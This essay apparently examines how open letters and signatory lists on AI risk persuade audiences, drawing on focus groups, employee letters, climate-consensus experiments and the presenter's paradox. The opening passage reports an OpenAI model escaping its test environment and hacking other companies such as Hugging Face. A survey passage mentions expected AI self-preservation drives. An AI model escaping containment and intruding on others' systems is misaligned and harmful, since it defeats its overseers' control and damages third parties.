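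The July script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

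This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives. Participants weren't randomly assigned to a script, since each month's groups all heard the same one. Focus groups are also usually small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their ratings. Engagious also made other changes to the August script. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which gave people a familiar reference point, and replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising.

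The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to interpret because the script named all three men together. Conservatives might have been reacting to only one of them, perhaps Musk, who is especially divisive. A script that cited only Amodei could have had a different result.

Even so, the finding fits the research on sources and arguments. The executives' names gave participants a reason to think that knowledgeable people were worried, and the Hugging Face story added a specific incident to worry about. Participants also didn't have to trust OpenAI to believe the story, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sceptics who think Altman is exaggerating the power of his models would find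 it harder to explain that report, since it came from another company.

The names may also have had less effect on support for policies than on whether people believed the warnings. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. An organiser might therefore be able to win support for testing without convincing people that Altman is sincere.

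### Employees who warned without their companies

The June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is harder to dismiss as advertising because it criticizes AI companies. Its signers wrote that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves. They argued that whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

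Speaking out could be expensive. The first commitment the signers asked of companies was not to enforce agreements against risk-related criticism or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, said he had given up his vested equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company. Even readers who had never heard of Kokotajlo could understand this financial sacrifice, and executives seldom make such a clear one when they issue warnings.

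The signatures on the *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* letter also suggest that people were afraid. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Of the seven signers who gave their names, six had left the companies listed beside them and one, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. Anonymity protects a signer but makes the signature less useful, since readers can't look up the person's job, record or motives. They have to trust the organisers that "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" is a real employee with relevant knowledge.

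Bengio, Hinton and Russell appeared below the employees, under a separate heading for endorsers. This arrangement made sense because the employees had seen the companies from inside but were mostly unknown to the public, while the three scientists had reputations to lose and readers could easily check who they were. A single list of all sixteen names would have hidden this difference, and some readers might have thought Hinton was describing his own experience at OpenAI.

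Readers still had to take much of the letter on trust. Its signers revealed none of the inside information they referred to, and they accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI could respond by talking about procedures, since it had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, according to The Decoder. Some journalists were also getting tired of letters by then. In *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI*, Fast Company Middle East asked whether these calls to action were bringing diminishing returns.

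### What the employees behind Pacing the Frontier add

Two years later, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in far greater numbers and with much less to fear. Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI's then-current employees had all signed the 2024 letter anonymously, but this time the company's chief scientist, head of safety and many engineers signed by name. This change is probably due in large part to the 2024 letter demanding concessions from the companies, while *Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to the US government.

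The table shows where the signers worked. The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* gives the number of signers at each company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signers at launch | Estimated share of staff | Position of the company or its chief executive |
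|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Company endorsed the statement; Dario Amodei signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Company endorsed the statement; Sam Altman did not sign |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment; Mark Zuckerberg criticised rivals' talk of "doom" |

Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. The Google figure seems especially unreliable, because he divided the number of signers from across Google by about 10,000 people, a small part of the company's workforce. The percentages also don't measure what the other employees think, since someone who hadn't signed by the first evening might have disagreed, been busy or never seen the text.

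Hardly any reader will recognise most of these names, but readers do recognise the employers, so "Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI" works as a source cue. It suggests that the signer can see systems the public can't, and still wants a way to slow down. By contrast, a celebrity signer such as Prince Harry knows no more about what is happening inside OpenAI than most newspaper readers do.

The statement begins from the premise that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Inside access makes these employees very well placed to report what their companies believe, but they are less reliable on whether the belief is correct, since people who work surrounded by it may come to share it. Thezvi similarly concluded only that many employees clearly expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

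The signer's job matters too. One signer at Google DeepMind wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he thought highly capable AI could go very badly. His signature is sincere but predictable. It's more surprising to see Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, or the staff who train OpenAI's largest models. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Readers would notice these cases more easily if the list showed everyone's specialty, but many entries give only an employer. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, whose views on automated research carry no special weight.

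Signatures from employees of rival companies also show that competitors agree, which a single celebrity's signature can't do. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the consensus was striking because the industry has so many bitter rivalries. If a warning were only a way to promote one company, its rivals' staff would have little reason to sign it. This argument is weaker against the charge that large companies are acting together to keep out small ones.

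The signers did not agree on everything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments some of them published beside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped any new rules wouldn't become excessive. Comments like these probably make the list more credible to careful readers, because they don't sound as if a communications team wrote them.

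Most employees who signed in 2026 probably risked little by doing so, though those who signed anonymously evidently saw some risk even in a letter that their bosses supported. Many AI employees hold shares or options in their companies, so they could lose a lot of money if the coordinated slowdown they asked for happened. The request was therefore somewhat against their interests, but it is much weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's decision to give up his equity, because he gave it up whether or not anyone listened to him.

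### What a company's endorsement does

Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed out that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman did not sign, as the Latvian news site Lasi.lv noted, but he told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

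This support is useful to officials because a company can at least say that it would like to let inspectors in or share data with a regulator. Engineers can't promise that their employers will do so, however many of them sign. Company endorsement also protects employees who want to sign. Someone at Anthropic who would never have joined the 2024 letter could sign this one without worrying about her job.

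The endorsement makes the list less informative about what the employees independently think. It is hard to tell whether an engineer at OpenAI signed out of alarm or because the statement had become the company's position. OpenAI also helped to write the text, so its 330 names probably shouldn't count as 330 separate judgements. In the terms of the river experiment, the warning is now closer to what an audience would expect these speakers to say. The size of these effects depends on how much OpenAI changed the wording, which is unclear from Altman's remark.

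Endorsement also raises the question of why the companies don't slow down themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, according to The Next Web. The statement says that any company or country that slows down alone will lose ground to the others. This is a serious argument, since one company's restraint might achieve very little, but it also lets a company support slowing down while continuing as before. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, only the option of one later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well destroy civilisation, criticised the statement for playing down the danger.

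A company can make its warnings more believable by giving something up on its own. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which is more than the petition's signatories asked of any company. A temporary pause after a security failure gives a sceptical reader better evidence than another signature, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would accept a long slowdown.

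Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment on the statement. On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and 61 of his colleagues signed anyway. They could not count on Zuckerberg's approval, and nobody can easily accuse them of repeating the company's message. Each Meta signature is therefore probably stronger evidence of what the signer believes than an Anthropic one, even though almost nine times as many Anthropic employees signed.

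## Long lists of names and the appearance of expert agreement

A long list can persuade people who recognise none of the names on it, because they may conclude from a thousand researchers' signatures that experts in general agree. The Center for AI Safety has said that it intended its 2023 statement to establish a consensus about AI risk. Experiments on climate change suggest that hearing about expert agreement has a large effect on what people think experts believe, a small effect on what they believe themselves, and almost none on which policies they support. A count of signatures is weak evidence of agreement, because it leaves out everyone who could have signed and didn't.

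### The gateway belief model

*Perceived consensus* is the share of experts whom an audience believes to agree with a claim. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed the *gateway belief model*, in which a change in perceived consensus leads to changes in other beliefs. According to the model, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists think humans are changing the climate raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more convinced that it is happening and more worried about it, which makes them more likely to support action.

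It is reasonable to follow experts who agree if they reached their views separately, since they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence if many of them signed a statement because they saw their colleagues' names on it.

To test the model, van der Linden and colleagues surveyed 1,104 Americans before and after most of them read a message about the scientific consensus. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group. The later effects were much smaller. An extra 10 points of perceived consensus went with 1.2 points more belief that climate change is happening (on a scale from 0 to 100), 1.5 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.7 points more worry. An extra 10 points of worry went with 1.9 points more support for action, while an extra 10 points of either belief went with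 0.8 points more support. If we multiply these numbers along every path in the model, a 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus should raise support for action by about half a point out of 100.

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The later steps of the model depend instead on a positive correlation between how much people raised their estimate of agreement and how much they changed their other answers. The first change may have caused the others, but some people may just be more willing than others to revise all their answers after reading something.

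A much larger experiment suggests that the first step is real and that Kahan was right to doubt the last one. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people and told some of them that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. This raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, belief that humans cause it by 0.10, and worry by 0.05. The estimate for policy support was 0.02, and the analysis slightly favoured no effect. Two thirds of the participants had degrees, so they weren't typical of their countries. The researchers were unlikely to be hostile to the model, since van der Linden was one of them.

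Većkalov and colleagues also told some participants that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This did not further increase worry or support for policy. Participants had already guessed about 84 percent on average, so there was little to correct. Longer lists of names on AI statements may likewise add little if the audience already assumes most experts are worried.

All these messages gave people a percentage. A list of signatories doesn't, so readers have to guess what share of experts it represents, and they can easily guess wrong.

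### Signers without a denominator

The organisers of the Oregon petition claim that over 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement that there is no evidence of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 31,487, including 9,029 people with PhDs. Numbers this large make scientists seem seriously divided.

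Readers can't judge how much agreement the petition shows without knowing how many people could have signed it. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, call it misleading because signers needed so few qualifications. The signers have science degrees, as do millions of people in the United States. They would make up about 0.6 percent of five million eligible graduates, or about 0.3 percent of ten million. Fewer than 1 percent of the signers, or about 300 people at most, had a background in atmospheric or climate science, according to van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. The petition is therefore compatible with 97 percent of climate scientists holding the opposite view.

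The petition can still change minds. Van der Linden and colleagues showed 2,167 Americans different combinations of the 97 percent message and an exact copy of the petition with its source removed. Some also read a warning beforehand. The general version said that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. The detailed version added facts about the petition, including that only a small share of its signers were climate scientists and that it listed false names such as Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

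| What participants read | Estimated agreement before | Estimated agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate (a word puzzle) | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| 97 percent message | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| Petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| 97 percent message, then petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| 97 percent message, general warning, then petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| 97 percent message, detailed warning, then petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

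*Average estimates of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, from the 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points.*

The petition alone lowered perceived consensus by 9 points, with almost the same drop among Democrats, independents and Republicans. It also cancelled the benefit of the 97 percent message when people read both. The detailed warning preserved about two thirds of that benefit, so people seem to discount a list once they know who is on it.

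Logemann and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data and found that the petition had also reduced worry and support for action. Support averaged 5.24 on a seven-point scale among people who had read the petition and 5.44 in the control group. The difference is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but larger than any effect the 97 percent message had on policy support in the 27-country test. Apparent disagreement may harm a cause more than apparent agreement helps it. The comparison is rough, though, because the samples were different and the petition made a claim about the evidence in addition to giving the number of signers.

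The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is close in size to the Oregon petition, with about 300 more signatures. The letter was much better evidence of expert concern than the petition was of expert doubt, because some of the world's leading AI researchers were listed near the top, but the totals don't show this. Breaking the total down by job helps only a little. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but doesn't give the number of signatories who worked on AI or the number of people who could have signed.

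The number of signatures can also overstate support for a letter, because some people sign without fully agreeing with it. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, signed the pause letter and then tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with the letter completely.

People who don't sign a statement don't necessarily oppose it, and that includes the Anthropic employees who hadn't signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. But readers learned much more from knowing that about a tenth of the staff had signed than from the number of signers alone.

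### What surveys of AI researchers show

Survey researchers start with a list of people to ask, so they can count those who disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research, and 42 percent of respondents thought it was too far away to worry about.

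If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them. These views are compatible, but a signature can't convey both. Someone who holds them could honestly sign the 2023 extinction statement or refuse to, depending on which view was more on their mind that day.

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. About a third of respondents agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while half expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation. Answers also varied by job. When respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6,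 academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. An organiser who recruited mainly through safety researchers could therefore produce a long and nearly unanimous list even though the field is divided.

The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who already find the risk plausible are more likely to read about it, so the concerned respondents' greater familiarity doesn't prove that the arguments convinced them. This weakens the case for giving the sceptics less weight.

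A survey's denominator is less useful when few people respond. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. Field also cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent of the thousands of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10 percent. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, and fewer researchers would probably now call advanced AI too distant to worry about.

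AI has no equivalent of climate science's 97 percent figure. Climate campaigners also had a large misunderstanding to correct. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2013 survey in which only 22 percent of Americans thought that more than 80 percent of climate scientists agreed about global warming. Publishing an honest figure for AI researchers might raise perceived consensus among people who think only cranks are worried, and lower it among people who assume everyone is.

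Publishing an accurate but middling figure for expert agreement could also reduce support for policies. Logemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people supported environmental policies less when they learned that 80 percent of scientists agreed, rather than 98 percent. But a government may have good reason to act on AI with far less than 80 percent agreement. If four in ten engineers thought a bridge had more than a 10 percent chance of collapsing, closing it would be sensible. Organisers might do better to say how large the concerned minority is than to imply that experts agree.

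### False names on the pause letter

Readers can treat a list of names as evidence only if the people on it actually signed. The Future of Life Institute gave out the pause letter under embargo in March 2023, but people shared it on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely. According to the institute, some of them "incorrectly and maliciously" added other people's names.

Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that two of the false names, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, appeared at the top of the list. Altman's was especially surprising because he seemed to be calling on his own company, OpenAI, to stop training its next model. When Gorrell asked about this, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name appeared on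 the letter again after the embargo ended. The next day, the rapper Ja Rule seemed to be among the top signatories.

Other impostors signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* repeats the Guardian's explanation that the organisers probably hadn't checked identities well enough before releasing the letter. That must be at least part of the explanation, since a leak could put unconfirmed names on a public list only if the form published names before anyone had approved them.

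The institute then stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up. It had told Vice that it had verified all the signatories through direct communication, but in its FAQ of 31 March it promised only that the names at the top of the list were genuine. By then the letter had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

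The false names were probably a small fraction of the total, but readers could not tell how small. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". Even famous people who had really signed then needed someone to vouch for them. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, vouched for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

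The mistake also gave some non-signers a reason to speak up. Without the false entry, LeCun might have ignored the letter, or his criticism might have embarrassed its organisers less. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he did sign a different AI statement two months later (Fortune, 2023). Anyone who remembered the March letter had some reason to wonder whether his signature was real this time.

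### Joke names and the Great Barrington Declaration

Opponents of a statement can also sign it as a joke. The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 opposed lockdowns and called for letting COVID-19 spread among people at low risk while protecting the most vulnerable. The Independent found dozens of fake names among the signatures, including "Dr Johnny Fartpants" and a "Dr Brian Blessed" who specialised in winged flight. The critic Nafeez Ahmed signed as "Mad Scientist" with an invented Harvard PhD, then described on Twitter how he had done it, according to the Washington Examiner. Supporters complained that others were submitting hoaxes to discredit the declaration.

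An organiser who opens a list to the public should expect pranksters. Hiding the names prevents mockery, but it also prevents anyone from checking them. Gigafact's *Have authors of the anti-lockdown ‘Great Barrington Declaration’ shared the identities* (2020) reports that the declaration's authors claimed that November to have the support of 50,000 medical practitioners and public-health specialists but had yet to disclose their names.

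The Daily Beast reported that two White House officials cited the declaration days after its fake names came to light. Officials who already like a statement's conclusion may not care much about the quality of its signatures. The fake names probably matter more to undecided readers and to journalists, who can write about "Dr. Johnny Bananas" instead of the argument.

### Vetting a long list

The most important precaution is to check each name before adding it to the public list. Removing a false name later doesn't help much, because people will already have shared screenshots. Organisers also need to check the famous names before sending the letter to journalists, since impostors are most likely to use those names and reporters are most likely to repeat them.

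The Future of Life Institute now confirms only some signatures individually. Its routine checks on the rest would catch a false signature in Xi Jinping's name, but they might miss one in the name of a little-known professor, because controlling an email address doesn't prove who someone is unless the address belongs to their university or employer.

At two minutes a name, checking all 134,015 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence would take one person about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. It would be quicker for an organiser to contact a random sample of signers and publish the results. If all the signers in a sample of 500 confirmed that they had signed, readers could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the signatures were false. Signers who didn't answer would make the result less certain, but a published error rate would still be more useful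 than a promise that vetting has improved.

The Oregon petition would be misleading even if all 31,487 signers were real, because its organisers present people with any science degree as if they could speak for climate scientists. An AI statement could avoid this by reporting how many signers have published research on AI, and roughly how many such researchers there are. For some groups, such as the staff of one company or the members of a professional society, organisers could ask everyone and publish the share who signed. The result would often make a less impressive headline but be much harder to dismiss.

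### When eminent experts disagree in public

Vetting can't remove dissent by people as eminent as the signers. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun are often called the "godfathers of AI", and Fortune (2023) noted that two of them, Bengio and Hinton, saw the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall, while LeCun did not. A reader who has heard only of these three will think that a third of the top experts disagree, however long the list is.

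A news report that quotes one signer and one critic gives them equal space, and van der Linden and colleagues cite research showing that such "false balance" easily lowers perceived consensus. In climate coverage this misleads people, because the critic represents only a few percent of specialists. In AI coverage it is often less misleading. After the pause letter, Vice quoted critics such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and some of the researchers cited in the letter also objected to it. Field's survey suggests that many of their colleagues agree with critics of extinction warnings.

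The critics don't all object to the same thing, however. Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but thought people were using them to distract from present harms. Gebru objected that the letter ignored many of the problems with GPT-4 itself. Neither objection is a claim that advanced AI will be safe, but a reader who learns only that "experts are divided" will probably take it as one.

The same split was visible when the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in 2025. The Decoder wrote that the statement exposed how divided the field had become, and mentioned LeCun's recent criticism of Dario Amodei. Thousands more signatures from the public would not have changed this. A signature from LeCun, or from another prominent sceptic who had changed his mind, would have done far more to make experts appear to agree, because it would have moved a name from one side to the other.

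## Whether lesser-known names weaken or strengthen a list of famous ones

Adding forty little-known assistant professors to a list of Geoffrey Hinton and a few other famous scientists could make the list look weaker, even if each professor is a respectable signer, because people often judge a set by its average quality. Experiments on product bundles and public-health advice found this penalty, but larger replications found a much smaller one or none. None of the studies described here tested signatory lists, so applying them to AI statements is an inference. If the penalty does apply to signatory lists, it is probably small, and organisers can avoid most of it by showing the famous names first.

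### Averaging names or adding them up

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people often combine information by *weighted averaging*, which means judging a set of items by their weighted mean and not by their sum. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, tested his formula on sources that people trusted to different degrees:

judgement = (w0·s0 + Σ wi·si) / (w0 + Σ wi)

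Suppose a reader is deciding how seriously to take a warning. Before she sees any names, she has a view, s0, to which she gives weight w0. Each name has a value, si, which is the judgement she would reach from that name alone, with no prior view, and a weight, wi, which is how much the name counts with her. Her overall judgement is the weighted average of s0 and the values of all the names.

A new name moves a reader's judgement of the list part of the way towards that name's value. If the existing weights add up to W, a name with weight w closes a fraction w/(W + w) of the gap. The name raises her judgement only if its value is higher than the judgement she has already reached, so even a signer she thinks well of can lower it.

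The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. On a scale from 0 to 10, three famous names are worth 9 each and five lesser-known names are worth 7 each. Every name has a weight of 1. A reader with a mild prior view (s0 = 5, w0 = 1) reaches (5 + 27)/4 = 8.0 after seeing the famous names. Adding the other five lowers her view to (32 + 35)/9 = 7.4. A firm sceptic (s0 = 3, w0 = 6) reaches only (18 + 27)/9 = 5.0 after seeing the famous names, and adding the other five raises his view to (45 + 35)/14 = 5.7.

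In an adding model, each name adds a fixed amount, whatever else is on the list. If that amount is a tenth of how far the name's rating is above the midpoint of 5, each famous name adds 0.4 points and each lesser-known one adds 0.2.

| Reader | Model | Before seeing names | After three famous names | After five lesser-known names as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prior view | Averaging | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
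| Firm sceptic | Averaging | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Mild prior view | Adding | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Firm sceptic | Adding | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

*Illustrative numbers on a scale from 0 to 10.*

If readers add the values of the names, more respectable names always help. If they average them, the same five names help with the sceptic and hurt with the reader whom the famous names had nearly convinced. More names worth 7 would bring both readers closer to 7, the sceptic from below and the other reader from above. An organiser who mainly wants to reach sceptics might accept this, since the readers who become less enthusiastic still take the warning seriously.

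### What exactly readers average

Birnbaum and colleagues' first experiment illustrates what the formula's two kinds of number mean. They asked 50 students to estimate the value of used cars, given the "blue book" value, a standard guide price, and the estimate of a friend who had examined the car. The friend was an ordinary driver, someone who had taken a few classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic. When the guide price was $350 and the friend said $700, the students' average estimate was $449 if the friend was the ordinary driver, $525 if he had taken the classes, and $592 if he was the mechanic.

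The guide price also mattered less when the friend knew more about cars. An averaging model predicts this, because giving one source more weight leaves a smaller share for the others. Under an adding model, the effect of the guide price would have stayed the same.

A second experiment, with another 50 students, gave a similar result for judgements of people. Students rated how much they would like someone whom one or two acquaintances had described with words such as "loyal" or "blunt". Each word affected the rating less when a second acquaintance had also given one. Two descriptions of a person don't contradict each other the way two prices do, so people seem to average even when they could add.

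In the car experiment, the friend's estimate was the value and his expertise determined the weight. All signatories endorse the same text, so on this reading an unknown professor is like an ordinary driver who also says $700. His opinion has less weight than the mechanic's, but it still raises the estimate. If the five lesser-known signers in the example have a value of 9 and a weight of only 0.2, the mild reader's judgement rises from 8.0 to 8.2.

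The illustration above instead assumed that a lesser-known name has a lower value. This makes sense if the reader judges how impressive the signers are and lets that impression affect her view of the claim. Even then, the extra names do little damage if she barely notices them. With a value of 7 and a weight of 0.2, they would lower her judgement only to 7.8.

Whether lesser-known names weaken a list depends on what readers think they are judging. Readers who want to know whether the claim is true have good reason to count each genuine signature as support, while those who want to know whether the signers are important may be disappointed after the first few names. A statement that gives no arguments probably encourages readers to focus on the signers' importance.

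### The presenter's paradox

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) argued in *The Presenter's Paradox* that people who put a package together expect others to add up its parts, while the people who judge it tend to average them. In each of their first four studies, some participants judged a package with or without a mildly attractive extra, and others decided whether to include the extra. Most of those deciding included it, but those judging rated the package lower with it.

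| What participants judged | Without the extra | With the extra | Choosers who included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An iPod Touch and cover, with or without one free song (price they would pay) | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| A hotel with a five-star pool, with or without a three-star restaurant (price per night) | $109 | $92 | 54 of 75 |
| A $750 fine for littering, with or without two hours of community service (severity from 1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.22 | 25 of 29 |
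| A $1,750 scholarship, with or without $15 for textbooks (generosity from 1 to 7) | 4.29 | 3.34 | 32 of 50 |

*Average ratings from the first four studies by Weaver and colleagues.*

The littering result is the most striking, since a fine plus community service is plainly a harsher punishment than the fine alone. Government employees chose the penalty, so the mistake isn't limited to students playing the role of hotel managers.

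The weaker extra, rather than the length of the list, apparently caused the problem. In a small follow-up with 19 people, adding a five-star restaurant to the five-star pool did not lower the price they would pay. Similarly, adding a second Nobel laureate should not weaken a list of signatories.

Weaver and colleagues thought the two groups differed because people assembling a package consider the items one at a time and keep whatever is good, whereas people judging it form an overall impression. To test this, they told some people to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression. The $15 for textbooks lowered ratings only among people forming an impression. Among the people choosing what to offer, 21 of the 27 memorising the parts included the money, compared with 13 of the 30 forming an impression.

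Many organisers probably work this way. They receive names one at a time and ask whether each would help the list, and an associate professor at a good university easily passes. A better test is to look at the whole list as a stranger would and ask whether it is stronger without the professor.

The last of the seven studies tried something like this. Participants imagined applying for a job as a film director, having made one five-star film and one three-star film. Those who first rated a portfolio with both films thought the five-star film alone would look better, while those who first rated the five-star film alone thought both together would. But the preprint reports an impossible average of 7.06 on what it describes as a seven-point scale, so this study deserves less confidence than the others.

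### Lists of reasons

Signers are separate people, so one could object that they aren't much like the parts of a product. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, studied sets of independent arguments, which are closer to a list of signers. For example, the fact that smoking makes clothes smell has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer.

The studies compared "top 10" lists from real campaigns with shorter versions containing only the strongest reasons. Among 34 smokers, those who read two reasons to quit rated the consequences of smoking at 6.39 out of 7, compared with 4.80 for those who read all ten. They were also more inclined to quit (5.36 against 3.90). In a study with 107 students, three reasons to vote produced a stronger intention to vote than ten did (6.25 against 5.54).

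The largest of the four studies found a smaller difference. In it, 223 people rated how convincing an advertisement for the University of Michigan was. Those who saw only the best reason to attend gave it 4.48 out of 7. Those who saw ten reasons, the last being that "you will never run out of coffee houses", gave it 4.01. More than 80 percent of the Michigan students who were asked to design the advertisement preferred all ten.

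These comparisons changed both the number of reasons and their average strength, and some of the added reasons were nearly trivial. A lesser-known AI researcher probably adds more to an AI statement than coffee houses add to a case for choosing a university. The results are therefore stronger evidence against padding a list with people who have no relevant knowledge than against including a competent expert who isn't famous.

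### Larger reruns found less

The iPod result came from only 42 people judging the packages. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels reran the study with 120 Americans in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (2014), and Krüger's dissertation, *The Relativity of Consumer Decision Making* (2015), reprints the details. The original design had a flaw, because the people choosing a package saw both versions side by side while those judging saw only one. The two groups might have disagreed because of what they saw rather than because of their roles.

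When Krüger and his colleagues showed both packages to people shopping for a gift, 82 percent chose the one with the song. People who saw only one package offered about the same for either, so the penalty didn't reappear. But only about 80 people were in that group, so the study could have missed a moderate penalty.

The marketing firm Speero later repeated the experiment with 596 people. Its undated report, *Does the Presenter's Paradox Actually Work in Digital Marketing*, was not peer reviewed. The average offer was $172 with the song and $183 without it, a gap of $11 compared with $65 in the original study. Speero's figures give a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of about $27 to an increase of about $5, so the true effect could be zero and is very unlikely to be as large as the first study suggested.

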